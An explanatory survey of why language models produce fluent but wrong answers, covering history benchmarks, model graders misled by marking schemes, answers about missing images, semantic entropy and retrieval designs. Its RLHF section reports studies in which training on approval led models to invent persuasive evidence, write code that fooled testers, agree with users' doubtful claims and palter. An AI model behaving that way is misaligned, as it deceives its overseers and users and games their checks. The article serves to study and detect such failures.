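*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of global coverage, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It used Seshat, a databank on more than 600 past societies, to test seven models on whether a society had a feature such as writing. The possible answers were "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent", so a correct answer also had to indicate whether historians have direct evidence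 or are inferring from indirect evidence.

GPT-4 Turbo did best on the four-answer questions, scoring 46% where guessing would give 25%. When the only answers were "present" and "absent", the best score by any model was 63%, where guessing would give 50%. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, GPT-4 Turbo got 28 on the four-answer version and 20 on the two-answer version. It therefore struggled mainly with the facts themselves, and having to distinguish evidence from inference added little difficulty.

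The regional results partly fit the idea that low scores reflect knowledge gaps. GPT-4 Turbo scored 38% on Oceania and 43% on sub-Saharan Africa, but Europe, at 44%, was hardly better and Latin America was highest at 49%. The results by period don't fit, because the model scored 55% on societies from 8000 to 6000 BCE and 39% on those after 1500 CE, even though the later societies left far more records. General knowledge may be enough to answer more of the early questions, such as whether a society had writing in 7000 BCE, when none did.

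Newer results on this benchmark are hard to find. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page lists seven models, and the top three all date from 2024. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) notes that researchers had not systematically tested dedicated reasoning models on history, although ProHist-Bench has since included several. The Seshat team has started using language models to collect data. In *Unravelling Hallucinations*, Holder (2026) describes using the models to search for events such as assassinations and civil wars in 571 societies, and the work people then had to do to check the results.

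Gaps in knowledge explain only some of the weak answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13 on ProHist-Bench with the standard prompt and 26 when Gao and colleagues told it to cover what happened, why, when, where, how and who was involved. The second prompt contained no historical facts, so the model must have left out a good deal that it could have supplied the first time. Some of its weak answers reflected a tendency to write general explanations, which the more demanding prompt partly corrected.

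In the Polish essays, GPT-5.4 correctly opposed a doubtful claim in only one of nine, compared with seven of nine for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, even though GPT-5.4 had a higher overall score. If missing knowledge were the cause, we would expect GPT-5.4 to have done better. Trzoss and colleagues attribute the result to a bias towards agreeing with the user's claim, which is a different problem from imitating form. They also conclude that on the hardest short questions, models lacked the ability to reason within a historical period more than they lacked facts. That is plausible where models recognised the documents but couldn't put them in chronological order, though a model can recognise a document without knowing its date.

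Invented archival references are the clearest evidence that language models imitate the form of expert answers. A model may footnote a letter it has never encountered, giving a date, a file number and a folio, whereas a historian who had never seen the letter would normally leave the footnote out.

A more direct test would give models the missing facts and check whether the errors remain. Gao and colleagues came closest by adding passages from Chinese Wikipedia to the prompt, but this did not consistently improve scores. They attribute this to the collection's lack of good material on ancient history, so the result doesn't show how the models would have performed with the books the historians used.

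## Why are well-formed wrong answers accepted, and which checks catch them?

Readers often have to judge an answer without checking every part of it, and the quality of the writing used to help. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things. But he says AI "has broken that signal", because its arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

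Fluent writing used to be a useful sign of expertise because people usually learn the form and content of a subject together. Someone who wrote like a mathematician had probably spent years doing mathematics. A language model can learn how a proof reads long before it can prove anything difficult, so a referee can now infer very little from fluent writing. A referee can also infer less than before from clumsy writing. In the October round of First Proof, some correct proofs got poor marks for exposition, and a referee who judged by style would have rejected them.

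Readers who can't check an answer's content can judge it only by its form. This is probably why crowd workers rated imitation models' answers so highly and programmers overlooked so many errors in ChatGPT's answers.

### Training on human approval

Readers' judgments also affect training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer. Developers want correct answers, but the reward measures approval, so a model can get a higher reward for errors that raters miss than for obvious ones.

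Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people could judge the answers of two models, both now old, with about 7 billion parameters each. One model answered two-choice questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs. For the story questions, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the story. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run it.

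RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people's approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Reward in training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
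| Questions | Reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The researchers had noticed that people usually try a program on two or three simple inputs, so during training they used two simple tests in place of human ratings.

Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes defended one option and then the other, or invented evidence unrelated to its answer. After RLHF, it argued consistently for one option and invented more persuasive evidence, including statistics. The programming model also began to write denser code with fewer helper functions. The students found this code hard to read, so they relied on the few tests they wrote themselves, which the wrong programs often passed.

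Later work has weakened this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each story to about 480 tokens, which left too little information to answer nearly nine in ten questions. The reward model was given only the question, the options and the model's argument, without any of the story. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

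Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three setups with a newer model, space to reason, and the full story for both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as it had in the original setup. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but may not fully explain why training made its accuracy slightly worse. They did not rerun the other two setups or repeat the tests with people.

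*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say many companies still cut long texts in training. The researchers also say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because people with little time can't check a long source either.

The study is therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but it illustrates that when neither the model nor the grader has access to the evidence, training can improve an answer's presentation but not its accuracy. Even the critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

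*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF raised satisfaction without making answers more trustworthy. After this training, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On a test of political neutrality, vague qualifiers rose by about 10% and empty rhetoric by about 6%. Unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) each rose by about 4%.

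### When a marking scheme makes a grader worse

Expert graders are scarce, so researchers and developers often have one model mark another's work. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) used Trojan-Bench to test how well this works. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors, such as a gap in the logic or a theorem applied where its conditions don't hold. Two experts marked each of the resulting 48 solutions out of 7, and their marks differed by at most one point 85% of the time.

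The experts gave one geometry solution 2 points. With only the problem for reference, the model Kimi-K2.5 gave it an average of 1.94 points over 16 attempts. It flagged an unproven claim that one shape was a trapezoid and a false claim that another was a rectangle. When the researchers added the official marking scheme and a correct solution, Kimi-K2.5 gave full marks in all 16 attempts. The scheme gave credit for proving that a certain point is the centre of the circle through a triangle's corners. Kimi-K2.5 awarded that credit even though the proof depended on the steps it had criticised.

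Giving the grader a marking scheme made it worse because it could match the solution to the scheme instead of checking the argument. Each line of a scheme describes part of a correct proof, such as the use of a certain theorem, so a wrong proof with the right outline contains something that resembles every line. The scheme also splits the grading into small decisions, so a grader can award points for step 5 without noticing that it depends on a mistake in step 1. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that a line worth three points also encourages a model to start from three and subtract a little. Without a scheme, the model has to follow the whole argument to give a mark.

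To compare models, the researchers measured agreement with the experts using quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often the experts gave mark i and the model gave mark j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often we would expect that by chance. A mark four points off counts 16 times as much as a mark one point off. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. The two experts scored 0.76 with each other.

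| Model | Agreement without scheme | Agreement with scheme | Average error with scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.08 | 2.9 points too high |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 1.9 too high |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.46 | 0.42 | 1.5 too high |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.37 | 0.47 | 1.4 too high |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.0 too high |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.6 too low |

Ospanov and colleagues conclude that stronger models avoid simply matching solutions to the marking scheme, because they carry an early error through to the steps that depend on it. The agreement scores support this, since the last three models in the table did better with the scheme. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still marked too generously, and Gemini sometimes made the same mistake as the weaker models. The experts gave one solution 0, but Gemini's most common mark for it was 6. Gemini deducted points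 for a wrongly defined graph at the start, then gave full credit for two later steps that relied on that graph.

Taking the most common of 16 marks for each solution did not reduce Gemini's average error, which stayed at 1.4 points. The 16 marks were identical for most of the solutions. Taking the most common mark can cancel out random errors, but not an error that a model makes every time.

The researchers got better results by having Gemini argue for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then judge how well each argument fitted the solution. This reduced its average error to 0.3 points and raised its agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63. To argue for a 0, the model has to look for a fatal flaw. The procedure also chose the lower mark in a tie, which would help any grader that is too generous.

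Trojan-Bench is small, and its planted errors are probably harder to detect than ordinary ones because the solutions keep most of the wording and outline of a correct proof. On another set of proofs, which models wrote in the usual way, Qwen3.5-27B reached an agreement of 0.80 with a scheme, compared with 0.36 on planted errors. The cases described in detail are the most extreme the researchers found, so a jump from 2 to 7 is not typical.

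### Generous marks for university proofs

Proofs that models wrote themselves can still mislead model graders. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 university mathematics problems. Both a team of 48 experts and seven models marked the proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Share of bad proofs passed |
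|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', but its errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Of every 1,000 proofs, the experts passed 677 and failed 323. DeepSeek-V3 passed about 128 of the proofs the experts failed and failed about 83 of those they passed. It therefore passed about 722 in total, although it disagreed with the experts about 211 proofs. Anyone choosing a model as a grader needs to know how many bad proofs it passes, as well as its overall pass rate.

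The model graders overscored proofs most in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object. In complex analysis, some gave lower scores than the experts did. A model may mark a proof down for omitting a routine step, even though human experts accept the omission. We would expect both errors from a grader that gives too much weight to whether a proof looks complete.

Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick judged proofs with denser mathematical notation slightly more favourably. The correlations were about 0.17 and 0.16, so notation density explains less than 3% of the variation in each model's judgments. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such pattern.

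The experts' comments show that they penalised false premises, missing assumptions and proofs of something irrelevant, while model graders often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. In one algorithms problem, solutions assumed that a graph was finite so that an induction would end, although the problem allowed infinite graphs. The same kind of false premise caused the wrong answers to Hairer's question. Gonzalez and colleagues do not report how often graders rewarded this error.

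More detailed instructions made little difference. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them, the correlation between its marks and the experts' went from 0.69 to 0.67. All of these graders date from before 2026, and newer models may grade better.

### Withholding the input

A grader can learn more by changing the question than by rereading the answer. If a model's answer depends on an image, document or dataset, its content should change when the grader removes that material. Its form may stay the same, because the question alone often suggests it.

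In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about images, without supplying the images or saying that they were missing. On average, every model described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time, without expressing doubt or mentioning that it had no image. With the extra instructions that testers commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

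The researchers use the term mirage reasoning for cases where a model describes an image it was never given. Some of the invented details were very specific, such as the number on a car's licence plate. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from missing medical images, 200 times for each of five image types. It reported diseases much more often than normal findings, and heart attacks and skin cancer were among the most common diagnoses. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a frightening diagnosis that wasn't based on any image.

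A mirage would be easy to detect if it usually led to the wrong answer, but on many tests it doesn't. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests of image and video understanding, with and without the visual material, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This share, called the mirage score, ranged from 60% to 99% on individual tests, with medical tests near the top. The score includes lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, a model that gets 80% right with images would have a mirage score of 31% from random guessing alone, because guessing gets 25% right. Guessing can't explain a score of 70% or more, so the models must also have used clues in the wording, general medical knowledge or memories of the test.

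To see how well a model could do with such clues alone, the researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions from a large chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A right answer and a convincing explanation therefore don't prove that a model used the image.

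When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it scored markedly lower than when they withheld the image without saying so. A test that asks for guesses will therefore underestimate how much a model can get right without the image.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answer to a question q about an image x, written M(x, q), with its answer to the same question without the image, M(∅, q). Similar answers suggest that the model may not have used the image, but they don't prove it, since someone might correctly expect a banana to be yellow and also look at the photograph. The paper therefore treats the comparison as indirect evidence.

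A related check is to give the model material with nothing to find. According to *LLMs are great at giving the expected shape of an answer* (2026), the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski generated 2,000 survey responses and labelled them "US", then copied them and labelled the copies "UK". He shuffled the two sets together and gave them to Microsoft Copilot to analyse. Although the sets were identical, Copilot described differences between the countries, drawing on cultural stereotypes. It did the same with five identical sets of 200. This was an informal test of one product on its default settings, and a model that counted the responses with code would probably notice the duplicates. But anyone with a spreadsheet can repeat the test before trusting an analysis of their own data.

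These checks do the reverse of the Face/Off experiments, which removed helpful names from code but kept its logic. Withholding an image removes the evidence but keeps the wording. If the answer stays the same without the image but changes without the helpful wording, the model is probably relying mostly on the wording.

### Asking a model to use what it explains

A definition is one of the easiest expert answers to imitate, because textbooks and websites repeat the common ones many times. Applying a definition to a new case is harder to do by imitation. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between stating a definition and applying it.

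In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem with that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme, then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as haiku, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could recognise examples, produce one under given constraints, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

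| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The reported rate for recognising examples is twice the share of wrong answers, so that random guessing on a yes-or-no question would score 1. Readers who miss this could think models misclassified more than half of the examples.

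Mancoridis and colleagues explain the gap by considering how exams work. A set of questions is a fair test of a concept for people if anyone who answers them all correctly would also classify every other example correctly. A few questions can be enough because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong. A model's errors might follow other patterns, so it could pass the same questions without being able to use the concept. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the legend.

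The contrast with people is probably too sharp. Many students can recite a definition they can't apply, which is why examiners also set problems. The practical advice doesn't depend on the contrast, though. If a model explains a theorem, a reader can ask it to apply the theorem to a small case with a known answer, or to say which condition fails in a given counterexample.

The failure rates are out of date. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. DeepSeek-R1, the only dedicated reasoning model tested, did no better overall than several of the others. Current models can prove new theorems, which requires using many definitions, so they would very likely do better on most of these tasks.

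### Asking again and comparing meanings

Withholding the input and asking for an application both require some thought about the particular question. Asking the same question several times is a more general check. If a model has no stored fact and makes up an answer, small random choices may lead it to a different answer each time.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a measurement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. As *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes, the method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups. "Lyon" and "She was born in Lyon, France" belong in the same group. Comparing only the wording would count the difference between them as uncertainty about the fact. The grouping uses a model that checks whether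 one statement implies another, and the model under test doesn't need to be retrained.

The spread is the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose you ask a model ten times where a little-known historian was born. If nine answers mean Lyon and one means Marseille, then

H = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.095 + 0.230 ≈ 0.33 nats

If four answers mean Lyon, three Marseille, two Paris and one Geneva, then

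H = −0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 1.28 nats

| Answers in each group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 |

A user could set a limit on semantic entropy, perhaps 1 nat, and have the system decline to answer above it. In the 4/3/2/1 case, this would stop the model from giving Lyon as a fact when most of its answers disagree. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy detected errors better than the probabilities of individual tokens. But the method can raise false alarms. If you ask for an example of a prime number, ten different answers may all be right.

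Its main weakness is that entropy measures agreement, not truth. If the historian was born in Grenoble and the model outputs Lyon all ten times, the entropy is zero, the same as for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say they detect only the subset of hallucinations they call confabulations, which are both wrong and arbitrary. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* similarly describes confabulations as answers that may contradict each other when the model is run again. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* notes that an explanation can also have low entropy and still be invalid.

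Repeated errors are common enough to matter, since many wrong answers passed the answer-twice safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested. Kimi-K2.5 also gave the flawed geometry solution the same mark all 16 times, an entropy of zero, and that mark was five points too high. A model can repeat an error because its training data repeated it, because a misleading name or marking scheme appears in every prompt, or because one wrong answer is much more probable than the others.

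Asking the model again won't reveal such an error. A reader needs evidence from outside the model's answers, such as the result of running the code, a proof that Lean accepts, or the document a footnote cites.

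## What does retrieval change?

Retrieval gives the model a document's text to work from as it writes. A reader who opens a cited document, by contrast, is checking an answer the model has already written.

A plain search engine compares a query with an index of pages and shows excerpts written by other people. The best match may be a bad page, but the engine cannot complete a partial citation by adding a likely year. If nothing in the index matches, the results are empty or plainly off the subject. A language model with retrieval still composes the answer, so the effect of retrieval depends partly on where the fetched text enters the process.

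### Mixing stored examples with the model's guess

The nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, is the simplest design to follow in detail. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) built it on top of an ordinary trained model. They ran that model once over a large collection of text and, at every position, stored the model's vector for the text so far and the word that came next.

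When the kNN-LM predicts a word, it computes the vector for the current text and finds the stored vectors closest to it (1,024 of them in the main experiments). Each one votes for the word that followed it, and closer ones count for more:

p_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σ exp(−dᵢ)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible next word, dᵢ is the distance to stored example i, and the sum covers the examples that y followed. The system then mixes these votes with the model's own probabilities:

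p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the stored examples get.

The little-known historian from the previous section was born in Grenoble, but the model gives Lyon a higher probability. Suppose the text so far is a short biography ending "She was born in", and the search finds three stored examples. One comes from an article about her, at distance 1, and its next word is "Grenoble". The other two come from articles about other historians, with "Lyon" at distance 3 and "Paris" at distance 4. The three weights are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, e⁻³ ≈ 0.050 and e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018, so "Grenoble" gets 84% of the total weight.

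| Next word | Model alone | Stored examples | Mixture with λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 20% | 11% | 18% |
| Paris | 15% | 4% | 12% |
| Grenoble | 2% | 84% | 23% |
| All other words | 63% | 0% | 47% |

The stored fact ends up ahead of the plausible guess only because the model gave the guess a low probability. If the model had given Lyon 50%, Lyon would still lead in the mixture, by 40% to 23%. Raising λ to 0.65 would put Grenoble ahead again, by 56% to 25%. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a λ of 0.25 worked best on text like the model's training data, and 0.65 when a model trained on Wikipedia had to predict books.

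Here, the model builds a sentence around content from the stored examples. This division of work isn't exact, because the store has an entry for every word, including "in" and "the". But the examples where the store helped most typically involved rare patterns, such as facts, names and sentences that nearly repeated the training text. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) points out that an ordinary model also chooses words by comparing vectors. The model compares the current text with one learned vector for each word in its vocabulary, whereas the store holds a separate vector for each time a word appeared.

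Khandelwal and colleagues measured the benefit with perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty per token, so lower is better. On Wikipedia articles, adding the store reduced a 247-million-parameter model's perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. The store contained only text the model had trained on, so it added no new facts. The model had evidently failed to retain, or could not recall, some of that text. In another test, a model trained on 100 million tokens with a store of 3 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 13.73, while a model trained on all 3 billion without a store reached 15.17.

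### Feeding passages into the network

A store with an entry for every token soon becomes very large. RETRO, the design in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), looks up longer pieces of text instead. According to *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023), this choice makes it possible to search trillions of tokens.

RETRO divides the text into chunks of equal length, say 64 tokens. After each chunk, it searches a database for similar passages. A second network, called an encoder, turns each passage into vectors, taking the current chunk into account. The main network then reads those vectors through extra attention layers while it writes the next chunk. In the notation used earlier for a transformer, some layers now make three additions to each token's vector:

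xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + cₗ + mₗ

The new term cₗ carries information from the fetched passages. RETRO therefore has no fixed λ. The network learns during training how much to use the passages at each point, but developers have to train it with retrieval in place.

The retrieved passages can supply the historian's birthplace, but RETRO's main network still generates every word, so the form of the answer comes from its weights. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) explains that the network can use only passages retrieved for the previous chunk. If the historian's name first appears halfway through a chunk, the passages available for the rest of that chunk may be unrelated to her.

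### Putting passages in the prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation adds fetched passages to the model's input. Without retrieval, the model computes p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). With fetched passages z, it uses the same weights to compute p(xₜ | z, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Suppose a user asks for evidence that naps improve memory. A search step turns the question into a query, finds several abstracts and puts them in the prompt above the question. The model can now copy the authors, year and number of participants from an abstract instead of having to recall or guess them. A search agent lets the model write its own queries. It might search for trials of naps, read the results, search again for one trial's sample size, and then answer.

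The model can combine retrieved facts as well as copy them. In one test question that Google published, it has to give the sum of the birth years of three boxers, one British, one Moroccan and one Danish, who competed at the Olympics in the 1960s. It has to identify the boxers, find their birth years on different pages, and add them to get 5,821.

| Design | Where the fetched text goes | Source of content | Source of form |
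|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search engine | To the reader | Authors of the pages | Authors of the pages |
| kNN-LM | Into the next-word probabilities | Stored examples and weights | Mostly weights |
| RETRO | Into extra attention layers | Passages and weights | Weights |
| RAG and search agents | Into the prompt | Passages, weights and working out | Mostly weights |

In the last three designs, the weights can still supply content.

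### Scores from memory and with search

Google's FACTS benchmarks test what a model can recall from its weights separately from how well it uses search. The memory test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) has 2,104 questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia contains every answer, so the models had probably seen the answers in training. The researchers kept only questions that five open-weight models all got wrong without search.

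The search test has 1,884 questions, most of which require several facts, like the one about the boxers. Every model used the same search tool. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, and the model gave no answer to the remainder. (The wrong answers may include a few that the grader couldn't decide.)

| Model | Right / wrong from memory | Right / wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
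| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 / 22 | 84 / 12 |
| Grok 4 | 59 / 34 | 75 / 19 |
| GPT-5 | 56 / 31 | 78 / 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31 / 55 | 73 / 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16 / 16 | 68 / 10 |

Gemini 3 Pro led both tests when Google launched the suite in December 2025. The models' scores are much closer together with search. GPT-5 mini is 60 points behind Gemini 3 Pro from memory but only 16 behind with search, presumably because a small model can read a page well enough even if it can't store the page's contents.

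The two tests use different questions, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the effect of search. Cheng and colleagues do report one comparison on the same questions, an early version of the largest group of search questions. The Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it. A search tool therefore helps little if the model searches badly. Models have since become better at searching. With the same tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64% on the full search test and Gemini 3 Pro scored 84%. Memory is improving too. Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the memory test, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025).

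SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used, allows a more direct comparison. Without browsing, GPT-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, according to Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*. With web search, it got 95.1% right, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). That is close to the highest score a model could get, because about 3% of the benchmark's own answers are probably wrong.

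Declining to answer reduces errors, as the answer-twice safeguard did, but it doesn't supply the missing facts. Kalai and colleagues note that, without browsing, the small model GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the SimpleQA questions and answered only 22% correctly. Search can turn many of those refusals into correct answers.

### Longer answers with citations

SimpleQA is close to the best case for search, because each question has one short answer that is already online. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to be harder. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test must cite a source for each factual claim.

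For the first three subjects, an automated judge picks up to five claims from each answer, opens the cited source (including PDFs) and looks for the claim. A claim fails if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support it. For coding, the whole answer fails if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. The table gives failure rates without and with web search.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
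|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Law | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Coding | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average failure rate of the 17 configurations tested. A true claim counts as a failure if the model attributes it to the wrong paper, so these rates don't measure the share of false statements. This rule especially disadvantages a model without search, which has to remember what each paper contains as well as the fact itself.

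Search gave no measurable benefit in two of the eight comparisons, GPT-5.2-thinking on law and Claude Opus 4.5 on coding. The small increases in those rows could easily be due to chance. On the legal questions, changing how long GPT-5.2 reasoned made more difference than search did. Its failure rate ranged from 25.7% to 33.5% across three reasoning settings.

All of these models are now old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor on conversations that users had flagged as wrong. The card doesn't compare results with and without search on the same questions, so the older results are still the better guide to what retrieval adds.

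### Scholarly and legal references

References should benefit from lookup more than most kinds of content, because nearly every word in a reference carries specific information and, for published work, the correct version is usually in a database.

Without lookup, models still get many citations wrong. In a news report reposted by Human Progress as *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, the AI researcher Akari Asai says that GPT-5 without internet access fabricated or muddled 39% of citations, about half as many as GPT-4o. HalluHard reports similar figures for claims about research papers and shows how search changed them.

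| Model | Wrong reference without search | Wrong reference with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% |

Search removed about four in five of these errors. Most of the remaining errors were claims that cited a real source but were not supported by it. The next section covers these.

A 7% error rate is still high for a document with a long bibliography. If each of 50 references independently had a 7% chance of being wrong, we would expect three or four to be wrong, and the chance that none would be wrong is under 3%.

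Fan and colleagues also ran a short test that helps explain why models invent details of real papers. They asked models about invented paper titles and about real papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models tended to decline questions about the invented titles and to give wrong answers about the real papers. This matches the earlier evidence on familiarity, since a little-known paper may have left some trace in the training data.

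An invented reference can also persist through a conversation. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. The first answer is part of the prompt by then, so the model can copy from it as it would from a fetched passage.

Fabricated references have reached the published literature, including papers by AI researchers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, where they appeared in at least 53 of the 5,290 accepted papers (about 1%). It also describes another analysis that found more than 50 in papers under review for ICLR 2026, including some papers that reviewers had scored 8 out of 10. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports that about 300 of 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 contain references that appear not to exist.

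Fabricated references seem to be increasing in computing education. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 of them in 14 papers. At SIGCSE TS, one of the field's main conferences, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, spread over seven publications. These numbers are small enough that one careless author can change them a good deal. A single paper from another conference contained seven fabricated references.

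The percentages from different studies aren't comparable, because each study distinguished fabrication from error differently. The computing education study confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references after strict manual checks, so its count is a minimum. *HalluCitation Matters* counted a reference if a manual search could not identify the work, which could include a badly garbled reference to a real paper.

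The counts also don't measure how often a current model invents a reference. They depend on how many authors use models, which models they use, whether search is on, and whether anyone checks the list. The total can rise even if models make fewer errors per reference.

Courts face the same problem. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers should be able to check easily that a published decision exists by looking up its citation in a database, but checking that a real decision supports the argument is harder.

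That difference may explain why search improved legal answers so little in HalluHard. Many of its legal questions require the model to apply a rule to a story. In one, a mechanic is accused of assault, and a witness will testify that he said the night before the assault that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to decide whether a court would admit the testimony. A search can find the rule and the leading cases, but the model still has to work out how they apply. With search, both models failed on about a third of legal claims. That rate includes both wrong references and unsupported claims, so it doesn't measure how often the models invented cases.

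### What retrieval costs and where it doesn't help

A kNN-LM needs storage for its vectors and runs a search for every word it writes. The version of English Wikipedia that Khandelwal and colleagues used had about 2.9 billion tokens, so the compressed vectors alone would take up about 180 gigabytes. Search agents run far fewer searches, an average of three to five per question in the FACTS test, but the model has to process the results each time, which adds computation and delay.

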